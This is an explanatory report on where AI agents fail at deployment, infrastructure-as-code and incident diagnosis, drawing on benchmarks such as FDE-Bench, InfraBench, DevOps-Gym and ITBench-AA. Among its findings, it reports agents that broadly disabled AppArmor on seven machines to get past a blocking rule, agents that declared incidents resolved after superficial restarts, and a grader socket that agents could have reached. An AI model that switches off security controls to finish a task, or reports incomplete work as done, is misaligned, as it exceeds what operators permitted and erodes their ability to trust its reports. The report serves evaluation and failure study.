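# Where AI agents fail at infrastructure work, and how engineers can record and study the failures

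## Infrastructure work and the agents that do it

Infrastructure work is the part of software engineering that puts programs onto machines and keeps them running. It includes setting up servers, networks and databases, releasing new versions of programs, monitoring the running system, and repairing it when it breaks. Many companies give the monitoring and repair to specialists in site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google more than twenty years ago. These engineers take turns being on call, ready to respond at any hour. In 2026, companies also give some infrastructure work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface, until it or someone else ends the run.

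A small online tea shop can illustrate infrastructure work. Its storefront shows the goods, its checkout takes the order, and its payment service charges the card. A database holds the orders. Everything runs on machines that the shop rents from a cloud provider.

### How a change reaches the customers

A developer at the shop notices that the payment service keeps looking up the same customer records. The developer writes a cache, which keeps each record in memory after its first use, and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code repository that a colleague can review before anyone merges it. The pull request starts the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, the automated steps that build the program, test it and, after the merge, release it. The tests pass in forty seconds.

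The pipeline packs the payment service into a container, a bundle of the program and the libraries it needs, which runs the same way on any suitable machine. Kubernetes is widely used software that runs such containers across many machines. It groups them into pods of one or more containers that start and stop together. The developer declares in a text file, called the manifest, that there should be three pods of the payment service, running a particular version, each with a memory limit. Programs inside Kubernetes, called controllers, keep comparing this declaration with what is running and correct any difference, so nobody at the shop starts pods by hand. To release the new version, the pipeline changes the version number in the manifest, and Kubernetes replaces the old pods with new ones.

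The shop also describes its database, network and permissions in files, which engineers call infrastructure as code. Terraform, a common tool for this, works in two steps. The "plan" step compares the files with the known state of the cloud account and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. The "apply" step then makes those changes by calling the cloud provider. If the developer asks for a larger database disk, Terraform can usually enlarge the existing one. But some settings can't be changed after a resource is created. If the developer edits one of those settings for the database, the plan shows a replacement, meaning that Terraform would destroy the old database and create a new, empty one. A long plan may show this replacement in only a line or two.

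### When the shop breaks

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in operations, traces the effects of one defect through a payment service. A developer forgets to limit the size of a cache, and the new version goes live at two in the afternoon. Memory fills up, and the program pauses more and more often to clear it, which slows payments. The checkout gets no reply in time and resends its requests, and the extra traffic slows everything further. By nine in the evening, customers are abandoning their orders.

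The shop has three kinds of evidence about how its services are running. Metrics are numbers sampled at intervals, such as memory use or the seconds a checkout takes. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. A trace records the path of one request through the services and how long it spent in each. The shop also has a service-level objective, a target for how well the service should work, which is that 99 percent of checkouts finish within two seconds. When too many take longer, the on-call engineer gets an alert.

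The alert is about the checkout, but the defect is in the payment service. This is common, because retries and queues can make an affected component look worse than the one that caused the failure. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), one of several benchmarks that now test agents on stages of this work, lists what the engineer must decide at this point: whether there is an incident (a disruption that calls for a response), which symptoms belong together, what changed, how to remedy the problem, and whether the service has recovered.

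Here the traces show requests waiting on the payment service, the release record shows a new version at two o'clock, and memory use has risen ever since. Diagnosis means combining this evidence to identify the fault. Mitigation means returning the service to health, whether or not anyone has understood the fault. Restarting the pods would clear the memory and relieve the problem for a few hours. Rolling back to the previous version would remove the cause. The engineer could also "fix forward" by releasing a corrected version, but that takes longer. Zhao and colleagues consider recovery complete only when the service meets its objective again and the queues of waiting work are back to an acceptable level.

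### How an agent works through the same evening

A harness is an ordinary program that surrounds the model and gives it tools, instructions and limits. The model reads the alert and requests a tool call, such as a query for checkout times over the last day. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the text the model reads before making its next request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a widely used agent, divides this cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that the phases blend together. The agent's trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and results.

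At the tea shop, the trajectory might begin with the checkout times, followed by a few slow traces, the list of recent releases and the payment service's memory graph. The agent then calls a tool that rolls the service back, and the tool returns a confirmation, which shows only that Kubernetes accepted the instruction. To find out whether customers can pay again, the agent has to wait a little and query the checkout times once more.

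Older automation follows the same path for every incident. An agent, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, chooses each step based on what it has observed so far, the causes it has not ruled out, a map of which services depend on which, and its operational knowledge. The step may be a query, a test, an action, a request for human help or a decision to stop. However sure the agent is of its diagnosis, it may take only the actions that policy allows without new human approval.

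Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that an agent in an ordinary session stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Unless the harness adds its own check, the model that did the work also decides whether it is done. For example, an agent may stop after reading the rollback confirmation because it judges the task complete, even if work remains.

### What sets this work apart from ordinary coding

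A coding agent that writes a sorting function can run the tests to find out within seconds whether it works. Infrastructure mistakes take longer to appear. The cache passed every test because forty seconds is too short to fill the memory. A manifest with the wrong port number is still valid, so Kubernetes accepts it, and the mistake appears only when a request arrives and nothing answers. By then the system may be serving customers. In *AI in SRE*, Google's reliability engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues point out that a development sandbox contains a failure, while a wrong action in production can disrupt a service immediately and widely. They add that an agent can spread the damage faster than a human operator would.

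Infrastructure agents also work on shared state. A coding agent usually edits its own copy of the repository, and conflicts with other people's work appear at the merge, but a cloud account has no such private copy. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two agents act on the same virtual machine. Agent A is trying to delete the machine permanently, while agent B is trying to delete it and create a replacement. If B deletes it first, A's attempt fails because the machine is gone, but A keeps retrying and destroys the replacement once B creates it. If A deletes it first, B finds the machine missing and creates a new one, so a machine still exists despite A's deletion. Each agent acts sensibly on what it can see, but the outcome depends on timing. The provider's error messages arrive only after the attempt and leave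 the agent to guess whether the cause was outdated information, an exhausted quota or somebody else's operation. Human teams handle these conflicts outside the cloud interface, by agreeing on time slots for changes and recovering manually.

Some actions cannot be undone. The shop can go back to last week's code, but a rollback will not recall confirmation emails or restore a database that has no backup. Agents have already destroyed production data. Code rollbacks are also becoming more likely to undo wanted changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how, when agents write so much code that dozens of changes land in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove security patches and bug fixes that arrived in between. Actions can erase evidence, too. Restarting the payment pods would bring checkout times down, but it would also clear the overfull memory that an investigator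 could have used to see which records had piled up.

An essay published in July 2026 by the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, argues that every real decision in operations draws on four things together: the code, the actual state of the infrastructure, the signals from the running system, and operational knowledge. Much of the operational knowledge is unwritten and known to only a few engineers. Some of it is in runbooks, which are written procedures for known problems, but these go out of date with the next change to the infrastructure. The essay argues that a stale runbook is arguably worse than none because it encourages confident but wrong action.

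Experienced engineers are fast largely because they have seen the system fail before. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* that most agents start every incident without that experience, like an engineer hired for a single incident. Their own system writes a playbook after each repair so that the next investigation can start from it. Such notes help, but their benefit may be limited. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie describes a recurring fault. When Claude's servers lose their cache of intermediate results, they must redo the work, so requests and errors rise sharply together on the graph. Asked about the graph, Claude would attribute the problem to increased demand and recommend more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Adding a line to the agent's instruction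 file fixed this particular mistake, but Palcuie believes the agent still mistakes correlation for cause everywhere else.

### Faults in the system and failures of the agent

The study of agents needs separate meanings for "fault", "error" and "failure", which engineers use loosely in conversation. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service that users receive deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. At the tea shop, the missing limit on the cache is the fault, the excess memory use is the error, and the thirty-second checkouts are the failure.

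A fault, an error and a failure can occur hours or months apart. A fault stays dormant until it produces an error, and many errors never reach a user. The shop's memory was already filling at four in the afternoon, when no customer could have known. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on. It need not be the first event, and there may be more than one root cause.

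An agent's failure is distinct from the shop's, because the agent stands outside the system it looks after. Avižienis and colleagues place administrators in the system's environment and define them as humans "or other systems" with authority to manage, modify and repair it, a definition that fits an agent with production access well. The agent fails when its work falls short of its task, whether or not the shop has trouble at the same time. If the agent blames the database and the on-call engineer rejects the diagnosis, the agent has failed, but customers notice no difference. If a data centre loses power, the shop fails and no agent is at fault. When an agent writes the wrong port number into a manifest and a reviewer merges it, the agent's failure introduces a fault into the shop's system, which can lie dormant until someone next deploys that service.

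Suppose, finally, that the agent restarts the payment pods, sees checkout times fall and reports the incident as resolved. The mitigation worked, since the service is healthy, but the agent never diagnosed the problem, and the cache is filling again. This is a silent failure, which sets off no alarm and looks like success until someone notices it. Anyone who counts agent failures by counting outages will miss it, at least until the following night. A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, such as treating a restart as a permanent fix.

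### What agents do in operations in late 2026

Google has described its own agents in unusual detail. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade autonomy from L0, where people carry out the work, to L4, where an agent manages an entire incident, including the unforeseen parts. A read-only system named AI Alert intercepts an alert before it reaches a person, spends about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs and recent changes, and attaches its findings with links to the sources. A second system, AI Operator, is the first responder, running several investigations in parallel and selecting a mitigation. An engineer must approve the step for critical operations (L2), but AI Operator proceeds alone in minor incidents (L3). It then waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert has not cleared. If it cannot find the cause or the case is outside its limits, it hands its whole investigation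 to a person.

AI Operator sends its requests through a separate gateway instead of running commands on production directly. The gateway first does a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without changing anything. It also checks that the action belongs to an open incident and looks for other actions under way. If the risk looks high, it downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks a human. Engineers can pause all agent actions at once with what Google calls a red button. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter account from Google, Malesevic and Heiser report that agents also draft incident reports and shift handovers and maintain playbooks, and that Google sees no need to replace conventional automation that already works.

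AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Google gives no figure for how often its mitigations were right. The measured gains come from tools that advise people. In a controlled comparison, showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigation by 10 percent, and dashboards that AI assembles for each incident cut it by about 44 percent for the incidents they support.

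Other companies differ in how much they let agents act rather than advise. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the Amazon Web Services team behind Kiro, a coding product. Of its tool calls, 96.9 percent only read data. When it took an alarm at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, it posted a diagnosis in under fourteen minutes, and the on-call engineer read it and made the decision. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude is the first responder when the company's CI/CD pipeline fails. Its fixes are mostly pull requests for the on-call engineer to review and merge. A separate agent at Anthropic changes live configuration by raising or lowering the share of traffic that reaches a new feature. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Cognition, describes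 a customer's agent with more freedom to act. It takes most engineering alerts first and often remedies medium-severity problems, or opens and tests a pull request, before it pages anyone.

These accounts come from companies that sell the agents, and they naturally feature successes. Researchers are more cautious about what they let agents do. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems based on language models. Fourteen only advised a person, six could investigate but not change anything, and two were allowed to change a system within tight limits. Neither of those two had been through a controlled trial of its effect on a live service.

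## Failures in deploying software

An agent deploys a program by writing files that other software reads, such as a Dockerfile, a Kubernetes manifest or a Terraform configuration. A tool can check within seconds whether such a file is well formed. Whether the file produces a working service depends on facts outside it, such as how long the program takes to start, which libraries its image contains, and the name under which the cluster stores the database password. Capable models now write well-formed files most of the time, and most of their failures appear only after that check.

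### How FDE-Bench grades a deployment

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 136 deployment tasks. In 37, the agent packages a single program as an image for Docker, a common tool for building and running containers. Another 43 use Docker Compose, which starts several containers together on one machine, and 56 use Kubernetes. The agent writes a new configuration in 66 tasks. In the other 70, it repairs a configuration that the researchers broke by introducing faults that engineers had reported on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Kubernetes forums.

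Each task has a ticket, written in the voice of a customer's engineer, and a specification of what the customer should be able to observe. One specification describes an inventory service for a depot. The service must answer on a given port, and its "ready" address must report success only while the parts catalogue is available. Newly added parts must still be there after the database container is replaced, and a monitoring tool must be able to read a count of requests. The agent chooses everything else, including the software inside the image and the timing of health checks. It has a shell and, in most tasks, 40 tool calls, but it never sees the checks that will grade its work.

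When the agent submits or runs out of budget, the grader keeps only the configuration files named in the task. It deletes the running environment, copies those files into a clean one and builds everything again. This removes any container the agent started by hand and any password it typed into a running pod.

The grader then applies four layers of checks:

- Build: the images build and respect any limits the task sets on them.
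- Readiness: every part of the system starts, reports that it is ready and stays ready for a set period.
- Behaviour: the service answers test requests correctly, the required metrics exist, and alerts fire during an injected fault but stay silent when nothing is wrong.
- Conformance: the deployment has the right number of copies, keeps images within their size limit, doesn't run as the all-powerful root user and contains no passwords in plain text.

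Each layer counts as 1 if all its checks pass and 0 otherwise. With b for build, r for readiness, e for behaviour and c for conformance, the score is

s = 0.25(b + br + bre + brc)

Because the score multiplies the layers together, an agent that fails an early layer gets no credit for later ones. Suppose an agent deploys the tea shop's payment service. The image builds, so b = 1, but the pods keep crashing and restarting, so r = 0. Every term after the first contains r, so s = 0.25(1 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0.25, however carefully the agent handled passwords and user permissions. If the pods had become ready and answered correctly but run as root, the score would have been 0.25(1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 0.75, which is still below the 1 required for a task to count as resolved.

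### Where seven models failed

Ding and colleagues ran each of seven models once on every task, using the same simple harness. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model resolved.

| Model | All tasks | New configuration | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0 | 62.1 | 87.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.9 | 50.0 | 88.6 |
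| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2 | 42.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2 | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9 | 36.4 | 68.6 |
| Mean | 67.1 | 51.3 | 82.0 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash's lead over Claude Sonnet 5 could easily be due to chance. The 30.7-point gap between repairing a configuration and writing a new one is much larger, and every model did better at repair. A broken configuration already contains most of the decisions that a new one requires, and it gives the agent a symptom to investigate. But the two groups consist of different tasks, so the gap also reflects any other differences between them.

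Of the 952 attempts, 313 failed: 52 at build, 110 at readiness, 97 at behaviour and 54 at conformance. About one in eight of the 900 attempts that built never reached a stable ready state. Of the 790 that did, 151 were still wrong, so nearly half of all failures would have looked healthy on the Kubernetes status page. The stage at which models failed most often varied. It was conformance for Claude Sonnet 5 and behaviour for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

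Only a third of the failures happened because the agent ran out of time or tool calls. In 203 of the 313 failures, including 49 of the 54 conformance failures, the agent had submitted the work itself. An agent that stops when it judges the task complete is most likely to be wrong about requirements that can be broken without causing an error message, such as a size limit or a rule about users.

There were ten tasks that none of the seven models resolved. All ten require new configuration; seven involve a single container image and three use Kubernetes. One of the Kubernetes tasks involves five services and a database migration that must be safe to run more than once, and five of the seven attempts at it stalled at readiness. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, resolved four of the ten in separate runs in July 2026. Those four successes were on earlier versions of the tasks, and two came before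 the researchers repaired a defect in the checks. A human engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 also resolved one of the ten.

Those July runs suggest that the table understates what the best models can do. Claude Opus 5 resolved 14 of its 15 valid attempts, on a selection that included several tasks the researchers considered especially hard. Nobody has reported a full run of the benchmark with a model that capable, so the failure stages will probably stay useful longer than the percentages.

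### Why plausible configuration does not run

A manifest with correct syntax can still fail if the program starts slowly. Kubernetes can check each container's health regularly with a liveness probe. By default, it probes every ten seconds and restarts the container after three consecutive failures. If the tea shop's payment service needs a minute to load its data, these settings will restart it after about thirty seconds, while it is still loading, and the cycle will repeat indefinitely. Ding and colleagues deliberately built problems like this into their test applications. Some warm up slowly, some connect to the database only when they first need it, and some use more and more memory after starting. Probe settings copied from a typical example fail on all of these. The agent can't see this in the manifest, so it has to start the program and watch it run.

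A health check can also be too easy to pass. To test whether the grader would accept an inadequate health check, the researchers submitted a deployment with an empty health probe, which succeeds whatever state the service is in. The deployment passed the readiness layer, and only the later checks stopped it from counting as resolving the task. In a real shop, if the "ready" address returned "OK" whenever the web server was running, Kubernetes would send customers to the checkout even when it could not reach its database. The depot specification rules this out by requiring the address to report failure while the catalogue is unavailable. An agent can confirm that the address does so only by cutting off the database and checking the response.

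Mismatched names across files cause another kind of failure. In one repair task, the manifest refers to a database credential by its key's old name. Each file is valid by itself, but the pods never become ready. An agent could get them running by pasting the password into the manifest. That would pass readiness but fail conformance, because the task requires the agent to restore the link to the stored credential.

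The single-image tasks that no model solved look like the simplest in the set. Building an image starts from a base image, which supplies the operating system files and usually the language runtime. Ding and colleagues attribute these failures to wrong base images, wrong versions of dependencies and rules about what an image may contain, and they note that the errors remained after forty steps of attempted correction. The requirements can conflict. For example, a size limit favours a slimmed-down base image, but a slim image may lack a library that the program loads only when it starts, in which case the build succeeds but the container exits immediately.

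Other deployments work only on the machine where the agent made them. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 each submitted an image that built correctly but had a name that existed only locally. The deployment failed when the grader tried to download the image by that name from a registry, a server that stores images. The task was partly at fault because the ticket did not mention the download, although three other models resolved it.

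The clean rebuild also exposes fixes that an agent made by hand. An agent may change a running container until the service responds, without saving the change to the files. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed the same problem on virtual and physical machines. In a network task, agents corrected a machine's live settings but didn't save them to its configuration, so a restart could undo the repair. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, agents passed 91.5 percent of the checks on whether a system worked and 80.9 percent of the checks on whether it would keep working. The two sets of checks come from different mixes of tasks, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. Gao and colleagues attribute the common failures to agents stopping at a visible sign of success.

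An agent can also get a deployment running by disabling security controls that block it. In one *InfraBench* task, the agent must set up a new installation of Ceph, which spreads stored data over many machines. In two runs, a single rule in AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what each program may do, blocked the agent, and the agent turned off AppArmor broadly across the seven machines. One of the two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the only model to average a perfect score on the task. The checks covered the finished storage system, and only a separate review of the commands revealed that the agents had disabled AppArmor.

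### How sound the FDE-Bench scores are

Ding and colleagues audited their own benchmark and had to discard its first results. The early specifications contained, verbatim, 58 of the 61 values that the hidden checks tested for. A script that copied the specification into configuration files, without using a model, solved the pilot tasks. The researchers rewrote the specifications and now admit a task only if their reference solution passes and three trivial submissions fail: the untouched starting files, the copied specification, and a stub program that only responds on the right port.

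None of the three resolves any of the 136 final tasks, but the stub still earns an average score of 0.44. This makes partial scores hard to interpret, so the share of tasks resolved is the better measure. Partial scores are especially hard to interpret on repair tasks, which start out partly working and earn 0.42 on average when submitted unchanged. Tasks that need new configuration earn almost nothing when submitted unchanged.

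A second audit found that an early set-up had given agents access to the control socket of the grader's Docker system, which they could have used to interfere with the grading. The researchers replaced that set-up and now test the isolation directly. To guard against models trained on the answers, they wrote every application from scratch, placed a unique marker string in the files and logged every download the agents made.

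The benchmark still has some weaknesses. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the results do not measure how much an agent varies from run to run. Seven checks still grade behaviour that no specification states, though no model's result depends on them. Timing can also affect grading. Two submissions in the admission test failed when the grading machine was short of memory and passed when it was idle. Repeated runs of the reference solutions on 30 tasks gave the same results every time, which suggests the checks are consistent, but those tasks make up less than a quarter of the benchmark.

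### An earlier measurement from DevOps-Gym

Before a team can deploy a program, build tools have to compile it and assemble its parts. *DEVOPS-GYM* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested this stage with 54 build and configuration tasks from Java and Go projects. In some tasks, the agent has to repair a build that fails, for instance because two libraries need different versions of a third. In others, it has to do something new, such as move a project from one build tool to another or prepare a release for several operating systems.

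The best agent, Claude Code running Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 51.85 percent of the tasks. The same model completed 42.59 percent in the OpenHands harness and 5.55 percent in Aider, so the choice of harness could matter more than the choice of model. These are 2025 models, and their scores are best read as a baseline. The agents were weakest at new configuration, a pattern similar to the later one in FDE-Bench. Claude Code completed two of the eight moves between build tools and one of the five release tasks.

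Tang and colleagues used the agents' logs to attribute 37 percent of the build failures to gaps in specialised knowledge, such as the steps a build tool performs without listing them. They attributed another 33 percent to poor means of checking files and dependencies, and 23 percent to losing track of the task over several steps. For example, an agent would fix the first error and stop before running the build again to find the next.

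A configuration file can pass validation and still be wrong. In one case, an agent had to write a release configuration for Caddy, a web server. The task explicitly asked it to set the build tags, which decide what optional code goes into the finished program. The agent's file covered the operating systems and processor types but left out the three tags that Caddy needs. The file was valid, but a release made from it would have been a different program from the one the project ships.

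### Terraform that validates and still fails

FDE-Bench leaves out Terraform and similar tools. An engineer can run two checks before Terraform changes anything. The "validate" command compares the files with the provider's schema, which lists the resource types and settings the provider accepts. The "plan" command previews the changes. Many studies add a third check, in which a policy program tests whether the plan contains what the user asked for.

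Weaker models typically fail by inventing settings. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write Terraform for 458 requests for AWS infrastructure, and only 27.1 percent of the results passed every check. Of the 774 technical errors they sorted, 326 were arguments that the resource does not accept, 104 were unsupported blocks of settings, and 44 were resource types that do not exist. Only 12 were plain syntax errors. The invented names usually look right, so they are hard for a reviewer to spot, but `terraform validate` catches them at once.

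Giving the model structured documentation raised the share of technically valid results from 37.1 to 75.3 percent. The share that also did what the user wanted reached 62.6 percent. Documentation lists the available settings, but it helps less with choosing the resource that a request calls for.

As models improve, more of their failures occur at later checks. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) updated an older benchmark to 186 AWS tasks and recorded which check each failed attempt didn't pass. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, failed validation on 144 tasks and passed every check on 14 percent. GPT-5.4 passed every check on 62.4 percent at the first attempt. It failed validation on 28 tasks, planning on 14 and the policy check on 28, so most of its failures were in files that the validate command had accepted.

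Feeding the error messages back to the model helps up to a point. When Jouini allowed three retries, the pass rate for GPT-4o with access to documentation rose from 70.4 to 84.4 percent. Most tasks passed within two attempts, and most of the rest used up every retry without success. An error message may identify an argument that the schema does not allow without giving the right one. Failures at the policy check rose from 9 to 14 in the same experiment, because more files passed the earlier checks. Eleven of those 14 disappeared once the model could read the policy. They involved arbitrary details that the request had never mentioned, such as what label to give a storage bucket. Those eleven failures reflect the benchmark more than the model, although an agent would fail in the same way on a real company's unwritten naming rules.

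Failures at the plan step can also overstate how often a configuration would fail in practice. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, found that 85.3 percent of GPT-5.4's configurations passed validation, but only 73.1 percent of those produced a plan. Across the seven models they tested, 346 of the 413 plan failures occurred because the model had declared a variable, such as a region or a network name, without giving it a value. Showing the models a well-organised example caused more of these failures, because they copied its variables along with its structure. Engineers often keep such values in a separate file, so many of these configurations might have worked in a real repository. In Jouini's tests, only about 9 percent of GPT-5.4's valid files failed at the plan step.

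Vargas and colleagues also ran two security scanners and found that validity was a poor predictor of security. WizardCoder, an open model, produced valid files 77.8 percent of the time, but none of them passed Checkov, the stricter scanner. Only 23.1 percent of Claude Opus 4's valid files passed Checkov, even when the prompt listed the rules the scanner would apply.

Most of these tests require writing a configuration from scratch, but engineers usually edit an existing one. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such edits to projects in the AWS Cloud Development Kit, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in ordinary programming languages. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34 percent of them. That model dates from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

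None of these Terraform and Development Kit studies created real resources in a cloud account, so they don't show how often a configuration plans correctly but fails when Terraform applies it. Well-known causes of such failures include a network with no free addresses left and an account that has reached its processor quota for the region. Li and colleagues want software to check these and other limits before a request reaches the provider. IaCGen, an earlier system for Amazon's own configuration language, deployed its output and returned the errors to the model. According to *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026), this made more configurations deployable, but security and the match with the user's intent stayed far lower.

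Even a deployment that finishes without an error can be useless. *Mono2Sls* (2026), a study of automatically splitting large programs into small cloud functions, counts a deployment as successful only if the functions can be called. It uses this test because a wrong path to the code in the configuration can make every function return the same server error, even though AWS created every resource as requested. *RIVA* (2026) describes how Terraform can also report success when a temporary fault at the provider has left a new server without its security group, the set of firewall rules that protects it.

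## Failures in monitoring and finding causes

A service that deploys correctly can still go wrong hours later, as the tea shop's did when its cache filled up. Someone then has to notice the problem and find its cause. An agent can do this work without changing anything, so its mistakes do no direct damage. But whoever acts on a wrong diagnosis will repair the wrong thing.

### Watching a running program

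Tang and colleagues' DevOps-Gym includes 34 monitoring tasks. In each one, a program runs inside a container, and the agent has to identify what, if anything, is wrong with it. The agent can use ordinary command-line tools such as `top`, which lists processes with their processor and memory use, but it can't read the source code or the configuration. The tasks cover six kinds of anomaly: memory leaks, disk space leaks, processor spikes, slow reading and writing, inefficient database queries, and running out of handles, the limited slots a program has for open files and connections. Some of the systems are healthy, which tests whether agents raise false alarms.

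One example is a file server that never releases large downloads from memory, though small downloads cause no leak. A single reading of memory use is almost useless, because 600 megabytes may be normal for this server. The agent has to take several readings over time and compare the growth after large downloads with the growth after small ones. The anomalies appear within 5 to 15 minutes, and a person needs 21 minutes per task on average.

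The best agent, Claude Code running Claude 4 Sonnet, named the right anomaly in seven of the 34 tasks, or about 21 percent. The same model got five right in the OpenHands harness, one in mini-SWE-agent and none in Aider. The prompt lists the possible anomaly types, and an agent that picked one at random would be right about one time in five or six, so even the best score is close to guessing. Like the build task results, these are from January 2026 and used older models, and newer models may well do better.

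According to the agents' logs, in 37 percent of the failures the agent ran a command once instead of repeatedly. A model receives no data between its tool calls, so one run of `top` gives it a single moment. In another 26 percent, the agent answered without monitoring the system or before finishing its checks. In 11 percent, it took repeated readings, but 10 to 60 seconds apart, which is too infrequent to catch a brief processor spike. In the remaining 26 percent, it had suitable data but misread it or offered no analysis.

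Agents also lost track of their own plans. In one run, the agent set up logs for processor use, memory and open files, then printed the processor log. The output exceeded the model's context limit, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the harness replaced the conversation with a summary. The summary mentioned abnormal processor activity, and the agent gave that as its answer without ever opening the other two logs.

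Fourteen longer tasks required the agent to build a program, monitor it, fix the problem and write a test. No agent completed all four stages of any task. Claude 4 Sonnet identified the anomaly in five tasks and fixed the code in three others, where it had named the wrong anomaly. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence of a correct diagnosis. Tang and colleagues explain that different performance problems often look alike in the code, so a fix can succeed by coincidence.

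### Naming the cause from recorded data

*ITBench-AA* (2026), by IBM and the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, avoids the waiting by using recorded incidents. IBM supplied 59 Kubernetes incidents, 19 of them unpublished. Each is a set of files containing the alerts, logs, metrics, traces, Kubernetes events and a map of the application. The agent searches these files from a command line for up to 100 turns, then submits a list of the components it identifies as the cause.

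In one task, users see errors from an application's frontend. The alerts show when the incident happened, and the traces and logs narrow the problem to traffic reaching the frontend. The Kubernetes manifests then show a network policy (a rule about which connections are allowed) that blocks all the frontend's ports. The correct answer is the policy alone, because the frontend is only where the symptoms appear.

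If an agent lists T true causes and F false ones, its score is

score = T / (T + F) if the list includes every true cause, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the tea shop's payment service is the only cause of an incident. An agent that lists only the payment service scores 1. If it also lists the checkout, it scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If an incident has two causes and the agent finds only one, it scores 0, even if it lists no false causes. The published figure is the average over three runs of every task. An average of 50 percent could mean a perfect answer in half the runs, or one true and one false cause in every run.

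When ITBench-AA launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46 and Qwen3.7 Max with 42. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2 percent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5, according to Artificial Analysis' leaderboard page, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. The benchmark has only 59 tasks, so the gap between the top two is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is better.

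Agents' scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 incidents. On average, the models named at least one correct cause in 76.0 percent of cases, but the exact set of causes in only 20.7 percent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 90 incidents from eight public collections and counted an answer as correct if the first component listed was a true cause. Its best agent, GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, reached 88.9 percent. Under that rule, an agent that lists the payment service first and the checkout second gets full marks, while ITBench-AA would give it half marks. The incidents and models also differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The lenient rule is probably more useful for an engineer who will check the top suspect first, while a strict rule makes more sense for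 an agent that will act on everything it lists.

### Why longer investigations found little more

At launch, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30 percent. Artificial Analysis and IBM attribute the difference to the extra components that agents find in long investigations. Some are symptoms, such as a second service that failed at the same time. Others are upstream mechanisms, such as the controller of Chaos Mesh, the program that injected the fault for the test. Each one lowers the score even when the agent has found the true cause.

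The penalty for naming the fault injector is partly an artefact of the benchmark, because a production system would not normally contain one. Listing symptoms as causes is a real error, because someone has to check and rule out each one.

A comparison between different models cannot show whether the length itself does harm. Bi and colleagues offer a better test because they raised the reasoning effort of the same model. The agents then made more queries and took 1.5 to 4 times as long, but accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points. When the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Luna, the agents made fewer calls and examined fewer components, yet accuracy rose by 14 to 18 points. Both changes made agents only slightly more likely to query the faulty component, but the stronger model was much better at recognising the cause in what it had seen. It was also more consistent, as the share of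 incidents that an agent solved in some but not all of its three runs fell from about a third to 7 or 8 percent.

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 diagnosis runs and found that wrong ones were longer. With the model Qwen3.5-Plus in the ThinkDepth.ai research harness, wrong runs averaged 50.7 rounds of queries and correct ones 43.1. Harder incidents would take longer anyway, so a long run is better treated as a warning sign than as the cause of the failure. Short runs don't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. GPT-6 Astra now uses the fewest turns on ITBench-AA, 12.9 per task, but is not among the three highest scorers.

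### What a snapshot leaves out

An engineer at the tea shop could place a test order, restart one pod to see what changes, or wait ten minutes to see whether memory keeps rising. A snapshot allows none of these actions, so it leaves out a large part of diagnosis, including deciding how long to watch, which many agents in DevOps-Gym failed to do well.

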